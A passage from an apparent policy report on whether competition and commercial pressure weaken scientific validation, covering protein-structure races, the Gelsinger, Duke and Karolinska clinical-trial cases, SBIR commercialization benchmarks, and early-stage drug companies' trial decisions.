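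P · mᵃ · e^(−(ρ + λ)m)

The best time to publish is when another moment of work adds as much as it risks, which gives

m = a / (ρ + λ)

The best time to publish does not depend on P, so a project's importance makes scientists hurry only by attracting rivals, which raises λ. With a = ½ and ρ = 0.25, a scientist with no rivals works for two years before publishing. If rivals raise λ to 0.25, the scientist publishes after one year, and quality falls by 29%. The effect is smaller in Hill and Stein's own model, because the runner-up still gets a reward, though a smaller one.

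To test the theory, they took 20,434 structures from the archive, each the first structure of its protein, and combined three measures of quality into one index. Resolution describes how fine the detail in the X-ray data is. R-free measures how well the model predicts data set aside while building it. The third measure counts atoms at angles that real proteins rarely adopt. They measured speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, which leaves out the often lengthy work of growing the crystal. They recorded a race when a second team had deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public.

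They also needed to measure how important a project looked before anyone had solved the structure. They used facts available at the start, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the resulting paper. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in citations, but it separates likely successes from obscure projects. They call the predicted value a project's potential and compare structures at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th.

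About 6% of low-potential structures were in a race, and high-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in one. The table shows the differences in speed and quality, with quality measured in standard deviations of the index.

| Comparison | Time from data to deposit | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential | About 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| High against low potential, same lead scientist | No clear difference | 0.5 lower |
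| High against low potential, beyond the gap in less competitive groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human against other proteins | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the quality gap between more and less important proteins. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. The second row shows that the same scientist did worse work on more important projects, which rules out the explanation that careless scientists choose fashionable proteins.

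The third row contains Hill and Stein's most persuasive test. Since about 2000, publicly funded groups called structural genomics consortia have solved protein structures to fill gaps in the range of known shapes. Their scientists have less to gain from being first, and they published a paper on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other teams. For unimportant proteins, the quality of the work was similar in both groups. As potential rose, quality fell much more steeply among the teams that competed for credit. It also fell somewhat in the consortia, perhaps because important proteins are harder in ways that size does not capture, or because consortium scientists care a little about credit too. Hill and Stein subtract the consortia's entire decline, so 0.4 is a cautious estimate.

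The consortia's record also suggests that faster work is not always more careless. On average, they finished their structures more than a year sooner than other teams, partly because they rarely wrote an accompanying paper. Yet they spent slightly longer on important proteins than on minor ones, whereas competing teams spent less time on the important ones.

Structures in a recorded race were finished about five months sooner than others, but their quality was almost the same, which fits less well with the other results. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that recorded races are a poor measure of this fear. So they compared human proteins, which draw more competition because of their medical uses, with those of other species (last row). This comparison assumes that only competition makes the quality of human protein structures differ from that of other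 species. Hill and Stein could check that human proteins were no more complex, but not that the two groups were alike in every other way. The case for an effect on quality therefore depends on several indirect comparisons that agree, not on the races themselves.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results and told them, at random, that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Among the 309 who replied, those told a rival was unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish, compared with 11 months for those told one was likely. The survey also covered six checks before submission, including repeating the key experiment, running further experiments and reviewing the computer code. The threat of a rival lowered the overall score for these checks by 3.4%, and the scores for repeating the key experiment and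 running further experiments by 5% to 10%.

This experiment is the closest the university studies come to measuring validation. Scientists said they would cut a third of the time but keep most of the checks, though they may have given the answer that sounded responsible. The project was also hypothetical, and only about one in ten of those invited took part. Hill and Stein repeated the experiment across other fields, including immunology, optics and social psychology, for 8,237 replies in all. Competition shortened the planned time in all eleven groups and lowered the score for checks in ten of them.

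Scientists seem to overestimate the danger from rivals. Even when Hill and Stein told them to imagine a modest project, they put the chance of a competitor at 57%, while only about 8% of the structures by teams outside the consortia were in a recorded race. The definitions differ, since the archive includes only rivals who deposited a structure. Losing a race also hurts a team less than people might suppose. In a draft of their companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention.

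A poor structure can still show roughly what a protein does, but drug designers need a better one. By one common standard, about 35% of the structures from competing teams had too coarse a resolution for drug design, and about 45% had too high an R-free. Hill and Stein found that the best later versions, made by other scientists, recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. The first improved version took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the best version took 4.1.

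Improving a poor structure is expensive because it usually takes a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that repeat structures, at about $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive began in 1971. The lower figure counts only repeats that recovered the full loss in quality, and the higher one counts every repeat. Assuming a lower or higher cost per structure widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. These figures are too high if later teams saved effort by building on the first structure. They also leave out the cost of any delay to new drugs, which would make them too low.

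Flawed structures are unusually easy to identify and redo because anyone can look up their scores in the archive. Clinical trials are harder to correct. Hill and Stein give the example of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which the company mistakenly gave some volunteers half doses. They think extreme time pressure probably caused the error. Correcting the study would have meant recruiting new volunteers and starting again.

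Scientists in these races compete for credit, so the results apply only by analogy to an office that wants license revenue. Some legal scholars have worried that patents have a similar effect, since the first to file wins and may do less to refine the invention, but a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, noted that this has been difficult to measure. The finding that carries over most readily is that the same kind of work suffers less when the people doing it gain less from being first. In the early days of structural biology, a custom reduced the pressure to race. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave them to finish. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and scientists now tend to keep quiet about what they are working on.

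## What happened when institutes had a stake in their own clinical trials?

A mistake in a clinical trial can harm volunteers directly. Three cases are unusually well documented because a death or a scandal led officials to open the files: a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, cancer trials at Duke University, and windpipe operations at Sweden's Karolinska Institute. In each, the institute running the treatment also hoped to gain from its success, though the possible gain ranged from company shares at Penn to little besides prestige at Karolinska.

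### Jesse Gelsinger and the University of Pennsylvania

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Tucson with a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot properly clear ammonia from the blood. In September 1999 he joined a phase 1 trial at Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. The researchers put a working copy of the missing gene into a disabled cold virus and infused it into the artery that feeds the liver. They were testing only whether rising doses were safe, so volunteers could expect no benefit.

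The institute's director, James Wilson, had helped found Genovo, a company with the right to market his discoveries. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, Genovo was paying the institute more than $4 million a year by 1999, and Wilson and his family held 30% of its shares. The university held another 3.2%. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000) put Genovo's contribution at 20% of the institute's funding.

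Estimates of James Wilson's stake in Genovo differ widely. When Targeted Genetics agreed to buy the company in August 2000, he was due stock worth about $13.5 million. He maintains that he made much less, and the buyer's stock did fall sharply. The legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010), in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, found that Penn's internal documents had implied a value of $28.5 to $33 million when the university approved the arrangement in 1995. The 1995 figure is the better guide to what James Wilson could have hoped for while planning the trial, but it was only a paper value for a very young company.

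Penn knew about the conflict of interest from the start. In December 1994 its technology transfer office asked the medical center's conflict-of-interest committee to review the arrangement. Members asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research when he had a financial interest in the outcome. The draft minutes of one meeting also include a question, missing from the final version, about how he and the university could avoid liability if a patient died. The committee let Wilson keep his shares but removed their voting rights, and barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board. He also gave up his share of royalties. These terms limited his control of the company, but he would still gain if the shares rose. The consent form disclosed that Wilson, Genovo and Penn had a financial interest in success, but not how large it was.

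The trial had stopping rules that should have worked regardless of anyone's motives. The protocol, the written plan for the trial, required the study to halt after a single severe (grade III) side effect. The FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000) listed five volunteers whose unexplained grade III reactions had not stopped it. The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) repeated the charge for only two, both with raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage. The agency had some part in this, since it acknowledged in the first notice that it had let the researchers enroll another volunteer after some of the grade III reactions.

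Reports to Penn's ethics board, which approves research on people, were also wrong. In August 1997 Wilson reported that no volunteers had had side effects, although all three treated by then had had mild ones. In August 1999, a month before Gelsinger's infusion, he reported no serious adverse effects, but the FDA counted six volunteers with grade III reactions since the previous year's report.

The protocol promised tests of the volunteers' killer T cells, which could reveal an immune response to the virus, but the laboratory never finished developing the test. Wilson told the FDA that he had lacked the money and staff. The test might not have helped Gelsinger, since Wilson's researchers later suspected a different branch of the immune system. But the shortage went beyond this test. *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009) recounts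 that a quality-assurance group of at most seven people covered up to seven drug applications, and that each research nurse oversaw as many as three trials. Wilson wrote that the study should not have gone ahead without enough resources. Because he was responsible for the safety margin, his account is direct evidence that it was thin.

On the FDA's reading of the protocol, Gelsinger should not have received the infusion. Volunteers needed an ammonia level below 70 micromoles per liter. The researchers had raised that limit from 50 and left this out of the list of changes they sent to the ethics board. The FDA's letter omits names, but the volunteer who is evidently Gelsinger had readings of 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. Wilson explains that ammonia fluctuates in this disorder and that the clinicians did not consider the excess medically important, but the protocol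 made no exception for such cases. Wilson had also agreed with the FDA that a man, whose condition might be more fragile than a woman's, could only be the third person to receive each dose, but Gelsinger was the second to receive the highest dose.

About 18 hours after the infusion he became confused and jaundiced. His organs then failed, and he died of a massive immune reaction to the virus on September 17, four days after treatment. The only person who had received that dose before him, a 19-year-old woman, had suffered fever and flu-like symptoms. With 95% confidence, her survival ruled out only death rates above 95%. Counting all 17 earlier volunteers lowers that bound only to 16%, and most of them received far less of the virus. A trial this small could not show that the dose was safe, so the volunteers' safety depended on the stopping rules and on what the team had learned from animals.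 The top dose was 17 times lower than a dose of an older version of the virus that had killed monkeys. Wilson had thought that improvements to the virus raised the true margin to between 100 and 1,000 times.

The consent form also left out the results of a related monkey study in 1998. Two monkeys developed such severe clotting disorders that researchers put them down, and a third, which had received the version of the virus used in the trial, became ill. All three had received about 17 times the top human dose. The team decided that the results added nothing new and could wait for an annual report to the FDA. Wilson now concludes that researchers should report such findings at once.

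The FDA accused James Wilson of "repeatedly and deliberately" breaking its rules, but no hearing tested the charge. Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled within weeks on undisclosed terms. In 2005 the Justice Department settled its own case, which alleged false statements to the government and the ethics boards. University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005) reports that Penn paid $517,496 and Children's National Medical Center, where a fellow investigator worked, paid $514,622. Under the settlement, Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and nobody admitted wrongdoing. *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania*, an earlier account of the case by Fretwell Wilson (2009), notes that no public court record of the trial's mistakes exists. The FDA's findings therefore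 remain allegations, although James Wilson has since conceded that a number of the government's allegations had merit.

An outside panel chaired by William Danforth, a former university chancellor, declined to assign blame. Its *Report of Independent Panel* (2000) observed that creating a gene therapy institute in itself puts pressure on the staff to run clinical trials, and that shareholdings by investigators or the university "may be ill advised". According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *External-Committee Recommendations Prompt Changes at IHGT*, Penn's leaders later accepted that it was very difficult to bring all the necessary expertise together in one institute.

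The institute defended itself in *Institute for Human Gene Therapy Responds to FDA* (2000). It admitted sending data on two volunteers' reactions months late, but pointed out that the FDA had had the data for over six months when it approved the highest dose. It also argued that nothing linked Gelsinger's ammonia level to his death, and the FDA had never claimed a link. Both points are fair, but they don't explain the report to the ethics board in August 1999. If the trial had stopped when its protocol required, Gelsinger would not have received the virus.

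Wilson said at first that the prospect of financial gain "played no role in any clinical decisions". He later argued that he had planned the trial before Genovo had funding, that the company gave the trial no direct support, and that the disease was too rare to interest investors. Steinbrook, however, lists Genovo among the main funders of the research and of Wilson's laboratory. The disease's rarity is also a weak argument, because the trial tested gene delivery to the liver. BioCentury's *Tiny Genovo lands Biogen as its partner* (1995) reported that the drug company Biogen would invest over $35 million in Genovo for rights that included up to 20 additional products for liver and lung diseases. By 2009 Wilson accepted that a successful trial could have raised Genovo's value and that he could not rule out that this had influenced his decisions.

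### Duke University's cancer predictors

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke published a method that used the activity of genes in a tumor to predict which chemotherapy drug would work best. Duke sought patents on the research, and a company hoped to sell tests based on the method. The work also brought the researchers and the university considerable prestige.

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, tried to reproduce the predictions and found elementary errors. Some gene lists were shifted by one row and so named the wrong genes. In other places the Duke team had swapped the labels for cells that responded to a drug and cells that resisted it, which could steer patients toward the treatment least likely to help. Baggerly and Coombes published their objections in 2007, but Duke still began three trials in which the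 predictors chose drugs for patients with lung or breast cancer. Bradford Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, raised similar doubts inside the university in 2008, to little effect.

Baggerly and Coombes warned in 2009 that the errors might be putting patients at risk. Duke suspended the trials that autumn and asked outside experts to review the method, but did not give them the statisticians' newest critique. The trials resumed early in 2010. They stopped for good only after *The Cancer Letter*, a trade newsletter, reported in July 2010 that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. By then, statisticians had been criticizing the method for three years.

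The harm is difficult to measure. More than 100 patients enrolled in the trials, and an invalid test influenced their treatment. But the choice was among established chemotherapy drugs, so a patient who did badly might have done badly anyway. Patients and their families sued Duke, which settled in 2015.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, examined the case in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). The report found that the researchers had not finalized their computer procedure before using it on patients or properly confirmed it on independent samples, and that Duke's oversight had failed to catch this. Federal investigators later found that Potti had also falsified data. In one grant application he reported that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. Potti settled without admitting or denying misconduct.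 Duke had defended restarting the trials by saying that its reviewers thought the approach viable, but those reviewers had relied largely on material from the laboratory under review.

### Paolo Macchiarini and the Karolinska Institute

In 2010 the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, recruited the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, who was already famous for replacing a patient's damaged windpipe with a donor windpipe seeded with the patient's own cells. A 2016 inquiry led by the former judge Sten Heckscher reported that university leaders wanted a prominent figure in regenerative medicine and hired him despite critical references. Judging by the official record, they were seeking prestige far more than money.

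At the neighboring Karolinska University Hospital, Macchiarini gave three patients plastic windpipes seeded with stem cells in 2011 and 2012. Nobody had shown in animals that such an implant could work. Swedish law requires an ethics board to approve research on people, but the hospital treated the operations as last-resort care, and no board reviewed them. In late 2011 Macchiarini and his colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the first patient had an almost normal airway five months after surgery.

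All three patients died, in 2012, 2014 and 2017, the last after years of further operations. In 2014, four doctors at the hospital who had seen the patients' records complained to the university that Macchiarini's papers misrepresented the results. The university asked an outside surgeon, Bengt Gerdin, to investigate, and he agreed with them in 2015. The university's head, Anders Hamsten, overruled him and cleared Macchiarini. After a Swedish television documentary discredited that decision in January 2016, Hamsten resigned, admitting that he had misjudged Macchiarini, whom the university dismissed.

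Later that year Kjell Asplund, a former head of Sweden's health and welfare board, reported to the hospital that the operations had lacked a sufficient scientific basis and should have gone to an ethics board. The university found Macchiarini guilty of research misconduct in 2018. In 2023 an appeals court convicted him of gross assault on the three patients and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

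Macchiarini argued that he was trying to save patients with no other options and that colleagues had shared in the decisions. The appeals court rejected the first argument because the patients could have lived for some time without the surgery. The second has some merit, since the hospital had allowed the operations, but it is more a reason to blame the institution than to excuse him.

### Money, prestige and haste

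Penn's financial stake is the best documented of the three, but nobody can show that money changed a decision there. Fretwell Wilson points out that a conflict of interest does not prove an effect on judgment, and that proof will probably never exist unless the researcher confesses. She adds that making Wilson sell his shares would have left Penn's own interest in place. Wilson thinks that academic recognition, which brings grants and promotion, is hard to separate from money as a motive. The Karolinska case suggests that prestige alone can defeat a safeguard, so the shareholding limits that Penn later adopted would have done little at Karolinska.

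The researchers hurried more in starting the trials than in running them. In all three cases, they began treating people while basic questions about the method were still open. The Penn team then took almost two and a half years to treat 18 people, and Wilson counted 86 communications with the FDA in that time. The team did sometimes hurry, as when it treated one volunteer 14 days after the previous one, although the FDA had asked for at least 30. Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) quotes Wilson's later warning against repeating gene therapy's "hyperaccelerated transition to the clinic" in the 1990s, for which he blamed scientists, charities and the press as well as investors.

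Late reporting, one of the failures at Penn, was common in gene therapy research. After Gelsinger's death, federal agencies learned that 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the previous seven years, many perhaps because of diseases they already had. Researchers had reported only 39 of these events promptly, or about 6%. The figures do not separate investigators who owned shares from those who did not, so late reporting at Penn is poor evidence that Wilson's shares caused the failures there.

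These three cases cannot show how often a financial stake leads to harm, because nobody had a reason to investigate trials that went well. By February 2000, more than 4,000 patients had taken part in gene therapy studies, and Gelsinger's was the first death that doctors attributed directly to the treatment. Even so, there is no usable rate of harm for gene therapy, because the late reports make any count of lesser harms unreliable. FDA inspectors found the violations at Penn by comparing the trial's records with its protocol. Making the same comparison for a random sample of trials, with and without shareholders among the investigators, could show whether a financial stake makes such violations more common.

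## Do the SBIR programs' commercialization rules squeeze testing?

Penn's stake in Genovo would have paid off only if the company did well, but for small firms in the SBIR program, the pressure comes from written rules. A firm that wins many awards and then sells too little can lose the right to apply for more. Nobody knows whether firms test less as a result, since none of the main evaluations of the program has measured testing. The strictest rules affect very few firms, and a bigger threat to testing may be that SBIR money runs out before most validation begins.

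### Where the money stops

SBIR Phase I pays for about six months of feasibility work, up to $323,090 according to OpenGrants' *What are SBIR and STTR grants?*. Phase II usually pays for 24 months of prototype development, up to $2,153,927 unless the Small Business Administration, which oversees the program, approves more, according to Mondaq's *Small Business Innovation Research SBIR 101 Following Re-Authorization*. Phase III has no time or funding limit, but the money must come from customers, investors or other federal budgets. GAO's *Increased Performance Standards Likely Affect Few Businesses Receiving Multiple Awards* (2024) lists "further R&D or testing" as part of Phase III. A firm can test during Phase II, but it needs a working prototype first, so any delay in building one leaves less time for tests.

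The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much testing a Phase II award could fund. The table shows the most each trial could cost if a firm spent all or a quarter of the award on trials and saw no harm in any of them.

| Rate of harm the firm wants to rule out | Trials needed | Most each could cost, using the whole award | Using a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2% | 1,500 | $1,440 | $360 |
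| Above 1% | 300 | $7,180 | $1,790 |
| Above 5% | 60 | $35,900 | $8,970 |

Regulators usually expect data from 1,500 patients for a long-term drug. Divided among that many patients, a Phase II award comes to $1,440 each, far less than it costs to recruit, treat and monitor a patient for months. The award might pay for a small early trial, but not for the trials needed for approval. Following patients for a year would also take up half of the award period.

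Medical devices can be much cheaper to validate. The FDA clears many of them as substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, often on the basis of laboratory tests that an SBIR award may well cover. In defense, a qualification test checks whether hardware survives the heat, vibration and shock of service, and it may destroy the unit. A budget of $35,900 per test is ample for a small electronic part but would not pay for one missile.

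Congress has tried to fill the gap after Phase II with several smaller programs. The Commercialization Readiness pilot lets civilian agencies spend some of their SBIR money on testing and evaluating Phase II technologies, and GovWin's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorized* reports that Congress has extended it to 2031. Another pilot lets a firm that has already won two Phase II awards for a technology apply for a third. GAO's *Small Business Innovation Research* (2024) found that only the Department of Energy's Office of Science had used this pilot, making seven awards between fiscal 2019 and 2024. By comparison, agencies made more than 5,000 SBIR awards in fiscal 2023 alone. The seven awards don't include help from NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which were exempt because they ran similar programs. Six other agencies never give a second Phase II award, so none of their firms could qualify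 for a third.

### What a firm must show to stay eligible

Every June, SBA checks whether frequent award winners have moved their projects forward. SBA's *Performance Benchmark Requirements* (2023) describes a transition benchmark, which compares a firm's Phase II awards with its Phase I awards, and a commercialization benchmark, which counts the sales and investment that followed its Phase II awards. In 2022 Congress added stricter versions for the most frequent winners, which took effect in April 2023.

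| Benchmark | Firms covered | What they must show | Penalty for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | 21 or more Phase I awards in five years | One Phase II award for every four Phase I awards | No new Phase I proposals |
| Stricter transition | 51 or more Phase I awards in five years | One for every two | At most 20 new Phase I awards from each agency |
| Commercialization | 16 or more Phase II awards in ten years | $100,000 in sales and investment per Phase II award, or patents equal to 15% of those awards | No new Phase I proposals |
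| Stricter commercialization | 51 to 100 Phase II awards in ten years | $250,000 per award | At most 20 new Phase I awards from each agency |
| Strictest commercialization | 101 or more Phase II awards in ten years | $450,000 per award | At most 20 new Phase I awards from each agency |

The penalties also cover Direct-to-Phase II awards, which go to firms that did the feasibility work with other money.

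Most firms never win enough awards for these benchmarks to apply. GAO counted 6,865 firms that won a Phase II award between fiscal 2011 and 2020, and 98% of them won 15 or fewer. For the rest, the commercialization threshold of $100,000 per award is low. Phase II awards in those years averaged about $1.26 million, so the threshold is about 8 cents per Phase II dollar. Firms with 50 or more Phase II awards reported 89 cents of sales and investment per Phase II dollar, and firms with 16 to 49 reported $1.15. Some firms may be near the threshold despite these averages, but GAO found few of them.

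Six firms failed the stricter standards in fiscal 2023, the first year they applied. Three of the six may already have become ineligible for other reasons, and a fourth had no plans to seek more than 20 Phase I awards from any one agency, which left two that might lose awards. GAO also applied the stricter transition standard retroactively to 2017 through 2021. Nine firms would have failed, and five of them would have lost an estimated 165 Defense Department awards worth $27.5 million, or about 0.6% of all Phase I money in those years.

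A standard can change how firms behave without penalizing any of them. GAO interviewed ten firms, and five said they could focus on lower-risk ideas that were more likely to win a Phase II award. GAO warned that these ten do not represent all firms. The interview answers also concern which projects a firm would choose, similar to the shift in topics found by research on patenting professors. A lower-risk project might need less testing and might be less useful, but neither means the firm skipped a test.

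The commercialization benchmark comes closer to penalizing caution, since a year of extra validation can delay the sales that count toward it. A sale counts equally whether the firm tested the product well or badly. Where a regulator must approve the product before sale, the firm cannot skip the required tests. Elsewhere, the benchmark rewards what is easily measured, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes. The ten-year window reduces the pressure, because sales from one project can make up for another still in testing, and awards from the two most recent fiscal years do not count.

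A firm also can't control some of its sales. Defense Department officials told GAO that the department often declines to buy successful SBIR technologies because its needs or budget changed during development, so the technology arrives too early or too late. A firm that expects the department to lose interest has a reason to hurry even without the benchmarks.

### The lapse, the 2026 law and a proposed new rule

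The program's legal authority expired on September 30, 2025. The Congressional Research Service reported that December that firms could continue work already under contract, but agencies had stopped inviting proposals and suspended new awards. In March 2026 Erin Neal, who represents firms that depend on these awards, said her clients were "running on fumes" (Zhang 2026, *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*). A firm short of cash could easily postpone testing, though nobody has reported whether firms did.

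President Trump signed the Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act, Public Law 119-83, on April 13, 2026. It extends the programs to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The act also creates Strategic Breakthrough awards of up to $30 million, which a firm must match dollar for dollar with new private capital or federal money from outside the programs. A full award and its match would total $60 million, about 28 times a standard Phase II award. That would provide $40,000 per patient in a 1,500-patient trial, which makes a trial of that size far more plausible.

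Only a few firms can receive awards near the $30 million ceiling, and sources disagree about how much agencies may spend on them in total. The Congressional Research Service says agencies may use up to 0.5% of their SBIR funds for these awards, whereas *SBIR STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider*, by the law firm Wiley, puts the limit at 0.5% of their extramural research budgets. Wiley's account fits the $30 million ceiling much better. Under its reading, agencies could spend nearly $700 million, or about 23 full-sized awards a year, while 0.5% of the SBIR awards made in fiscal 2022 would be $22 million, less than one full-sized award.

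The firm must already have won a Phase II award and shown through market research that its technology is an effective solution. The Defense Department also requires that the technology have reached a "necessary level of readiness" and that a senior acquisition official commit to including it in the department's budget plan. These conditions favor projects that already look finished, so a firm that needs money to learn whether its product is safe may not qualify.

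Agencies can pay the award in installments over at most 48 months, as the firm meets development or production milestones. An agency could make a completed test one of the milestones and so pay directly for validation. But if the milestone required a successful result, the firm would have the same reason to avoid hard tests as managers of weapons programs do.

SBA then proposed a tougher commercialization benchmark in September 2026. Under SBA's *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization* (2026), a firm with more than 25 Phase II awards in five years would have to earn at least 33% of its revenue over three years from sources other than Phase I and Phase II awards. The share would rise to 50% in fiscal 2028. A firm that fell short could not apply for new Phase I or Direct-to-Phase II awards for a year. The rule would replace the existing benchmark, which firms can meet with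 either $100,000 per award or enough patents.

In SBA's example, a firm has $4 million in revenue, of which $1.2 million, or 30%, comes from outside the awards, so it would fail. If its award income stayed at $2.8 million, it would need about $1.4 million from outside to pass in 2027 and $2.8 million in 2028. Government contracts and Phase III awards count toward outside revenue, along with private sales, so a defense firm would not have to find civilian customers.

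The proposed benchmark may be harder than the current one on firms with long validation periods. The current benchmark counts investment, so money that investors put into a clinical trial helps a firm pass. The proposed one counts revenue, which does not normally include money from selling shares. A company that spent three years running a trial on investors' money, with nothing to sell, could pass the current benchmark and fail the new one. SBA's notice does not discuss this.

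The proposal would cover few firms. Jerry Coughter of SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, counted 27 firms with more than 25 Phase II awards between 2021 and 2025, but could not tell how many would miss the benchmark. SBA planned for the rule to take effect on November 15, 2026, two weeks after public comments closed. It is unclear whether SBA published a final version on schedule. Either way, the first assessment is due on June 1, 2027, so the new benchmark has not yet barred any firm.

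### What the evaluations count

*Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (Cohen, Feldman and Stern, 2026) summarizes the National Academies' agency-by-agency reviews of the programs, in which all three writers took part. Firms with Defense Department awards attracted more than $4 of other defense funding for each SBIR or STTR dollar. For each patent that grew out of an Energy Department award, other inventors produced three more. Firms backed by the National Science Foundation were more likely than firms without awards to publish, patent, raise private capital or go public. At the NIH, about a third of award winners later received a trademark or FDA clearance to sell a drug or device.

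FDA clearance shows that a product met a regulator's standard, but a trademark requires no testing, so the combined figure is hard to interpret. The reviewers also found that NIH's small-business awards led to about as many clinical studies per dollar as its main research grants. This is the closest any of these evaluations comes to measuring test effort, but it leaves out how many patients each study had, whether the firm had planned a larger one, and what happened to patients after the product went on sale.

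GAO has compared firms by sales, investment and patents, none of which measures safety. The sales data are also poor. In *Better Data Could Improve Insight into Companies' Success* (2026), GAO found that firms had filed the required commercialization reports for less than half of their past awards. SBA officials said they would not consider the data reliable without verification, even if more firms reported. The 2026 law adds fields to the government's award database, but none covers testing. According to GovWin, they identify types of award and contract, such as Phase III subcontracts.

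The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) examined the stricter standards of 2022 and concluded that they burden the whole program while applying to very few firms, and that limits on frequent winners could harm the defense industry. From fiscal 2012 to 2018, about 60% of the Phase I awards to the most experienced firms led to Phase II, compared with 45% to 50% for other firms. These rates are a reason to doubt that frequent winners are weak performers, but they are weak evidence about the firms' testing, because a firm wins a Phase II award before most validation begins.

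Cohen, Feldman and Stern warn against judging the programs by any single outcome. They want continued support for biomedical firms through clinical and regulatory stages, and more flexibility for technologies that cost more to develop than a standard award allows. Both changes would probably help validation, though their purpose is to get more technologies into use.

### Data that would settle the question

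An investigator would need to know which tests a firm planned when it won a Phase II award, which it completed before its first sale, what they cost, and why it dropped any. Firms already have to update their commercialization records when they apply for a new Phase II award and when an award ends, so SBA could ask for these facts at the same time. Someone would then have to match them with recalls, injury reports or failures in service. Few firms file the current reports, so SBA would also have to enforce the requirement.

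An investigator could compare how testing changed in firms just above and just below 50 Phase I awards, since only those above became subject to the stricter transition standard in 2023. But few firms are that close to the threshold, and a firm can stay below it by turning down work.

The 2025 lapse offers a better comparison because it stopped new awards for every firm on the same date. Some firms won Phase II awards in September 2025, while others with similar projects had to wait at least until the following spring. If the second group later ran fewer tests per product, a shortage of money would be the likely reason. This would measure how much testing depends on steady funding, but not the effect of the benchmarks.

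The benchmarks matter most for firms funded by the Defense Department, but the best records of testing come from health firms. An investigator could start with health firms today, because ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, lists the planned and actual number of patients in a trial. However, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, made only 4% of the Phase II awards that GAO traced to the most frequent winners. The Defense Department made 76%, and many of its test reports are not public.

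## Do firms under commercial pressure go ahead on weaker evidence?

Clinical trials are better documented than most SBIR projects. A drug company must decide after each trial phase whether to start the next, so economists can see what the company knew, whether it went ahead and how the drug performed afterwards. They can also compare companies with different things to lose by stopping. Most of these comparisons cover which drugs companies carry forward, how long they test them and what they report. Few follow patients after launch.

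### Companies with only one drug

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared 235 cancer drugs from publicly traded companies that entered phase 1 trials between 1990 and 2002. They classed companies with yearly revenue of $30 million or less as early-stage. These companies usually had no products on the market and one or two drugs in development. Mature companies had products to sell and other candidates to turn to if one failed.

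Their hypothesis is that the managers of a one-drug company are too slow to give the drug up. Suppose a phase 2 trial costs I and succeeds with probability p, success is worth X, and the company could sell an abandoned drug for A. Shareholders do best if the company goes ahead only when

pX − I ≥ A

Stopping would cost the manager something more, such as a job or expertise that is useful only on this drug. If b is the value of avoiding that loss, the manager goes ahead when

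pX − I + b ≥ A

For example, if the trial costs $20 million, success is worth $200 million and an abandoned drug is worth nothing, shareholders would want at least a 10% chance of success. A manager who gets a private benefit b of $10 million from running the trial would accept 5%. A company with no cash could not run the trial at 5%, because it would need outside investors, who would lose money on average.

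The results fit quite well with the idea that firms under commercial pressure go ahead on weaker evidence. Early-stage companies took 61% of their drugs into phase 2 within two years, compared with 45% for mature companies. The table divides the early-stage companies by how much cash they held.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, under $30 million in cash | Early-stage, with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
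| Drugs in phase 1 | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered phase 2 within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, entered phase 3 within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |
| Share of all phase 1 drugs that got that far | 16% | 13% | 2% |

The early-stage companies' drugs also did worse in phase 2. On average, tumors shrank in 6% of patients, compared with 12% in the mature companies' trials. The average was 4% at early-stage companies with more cash.

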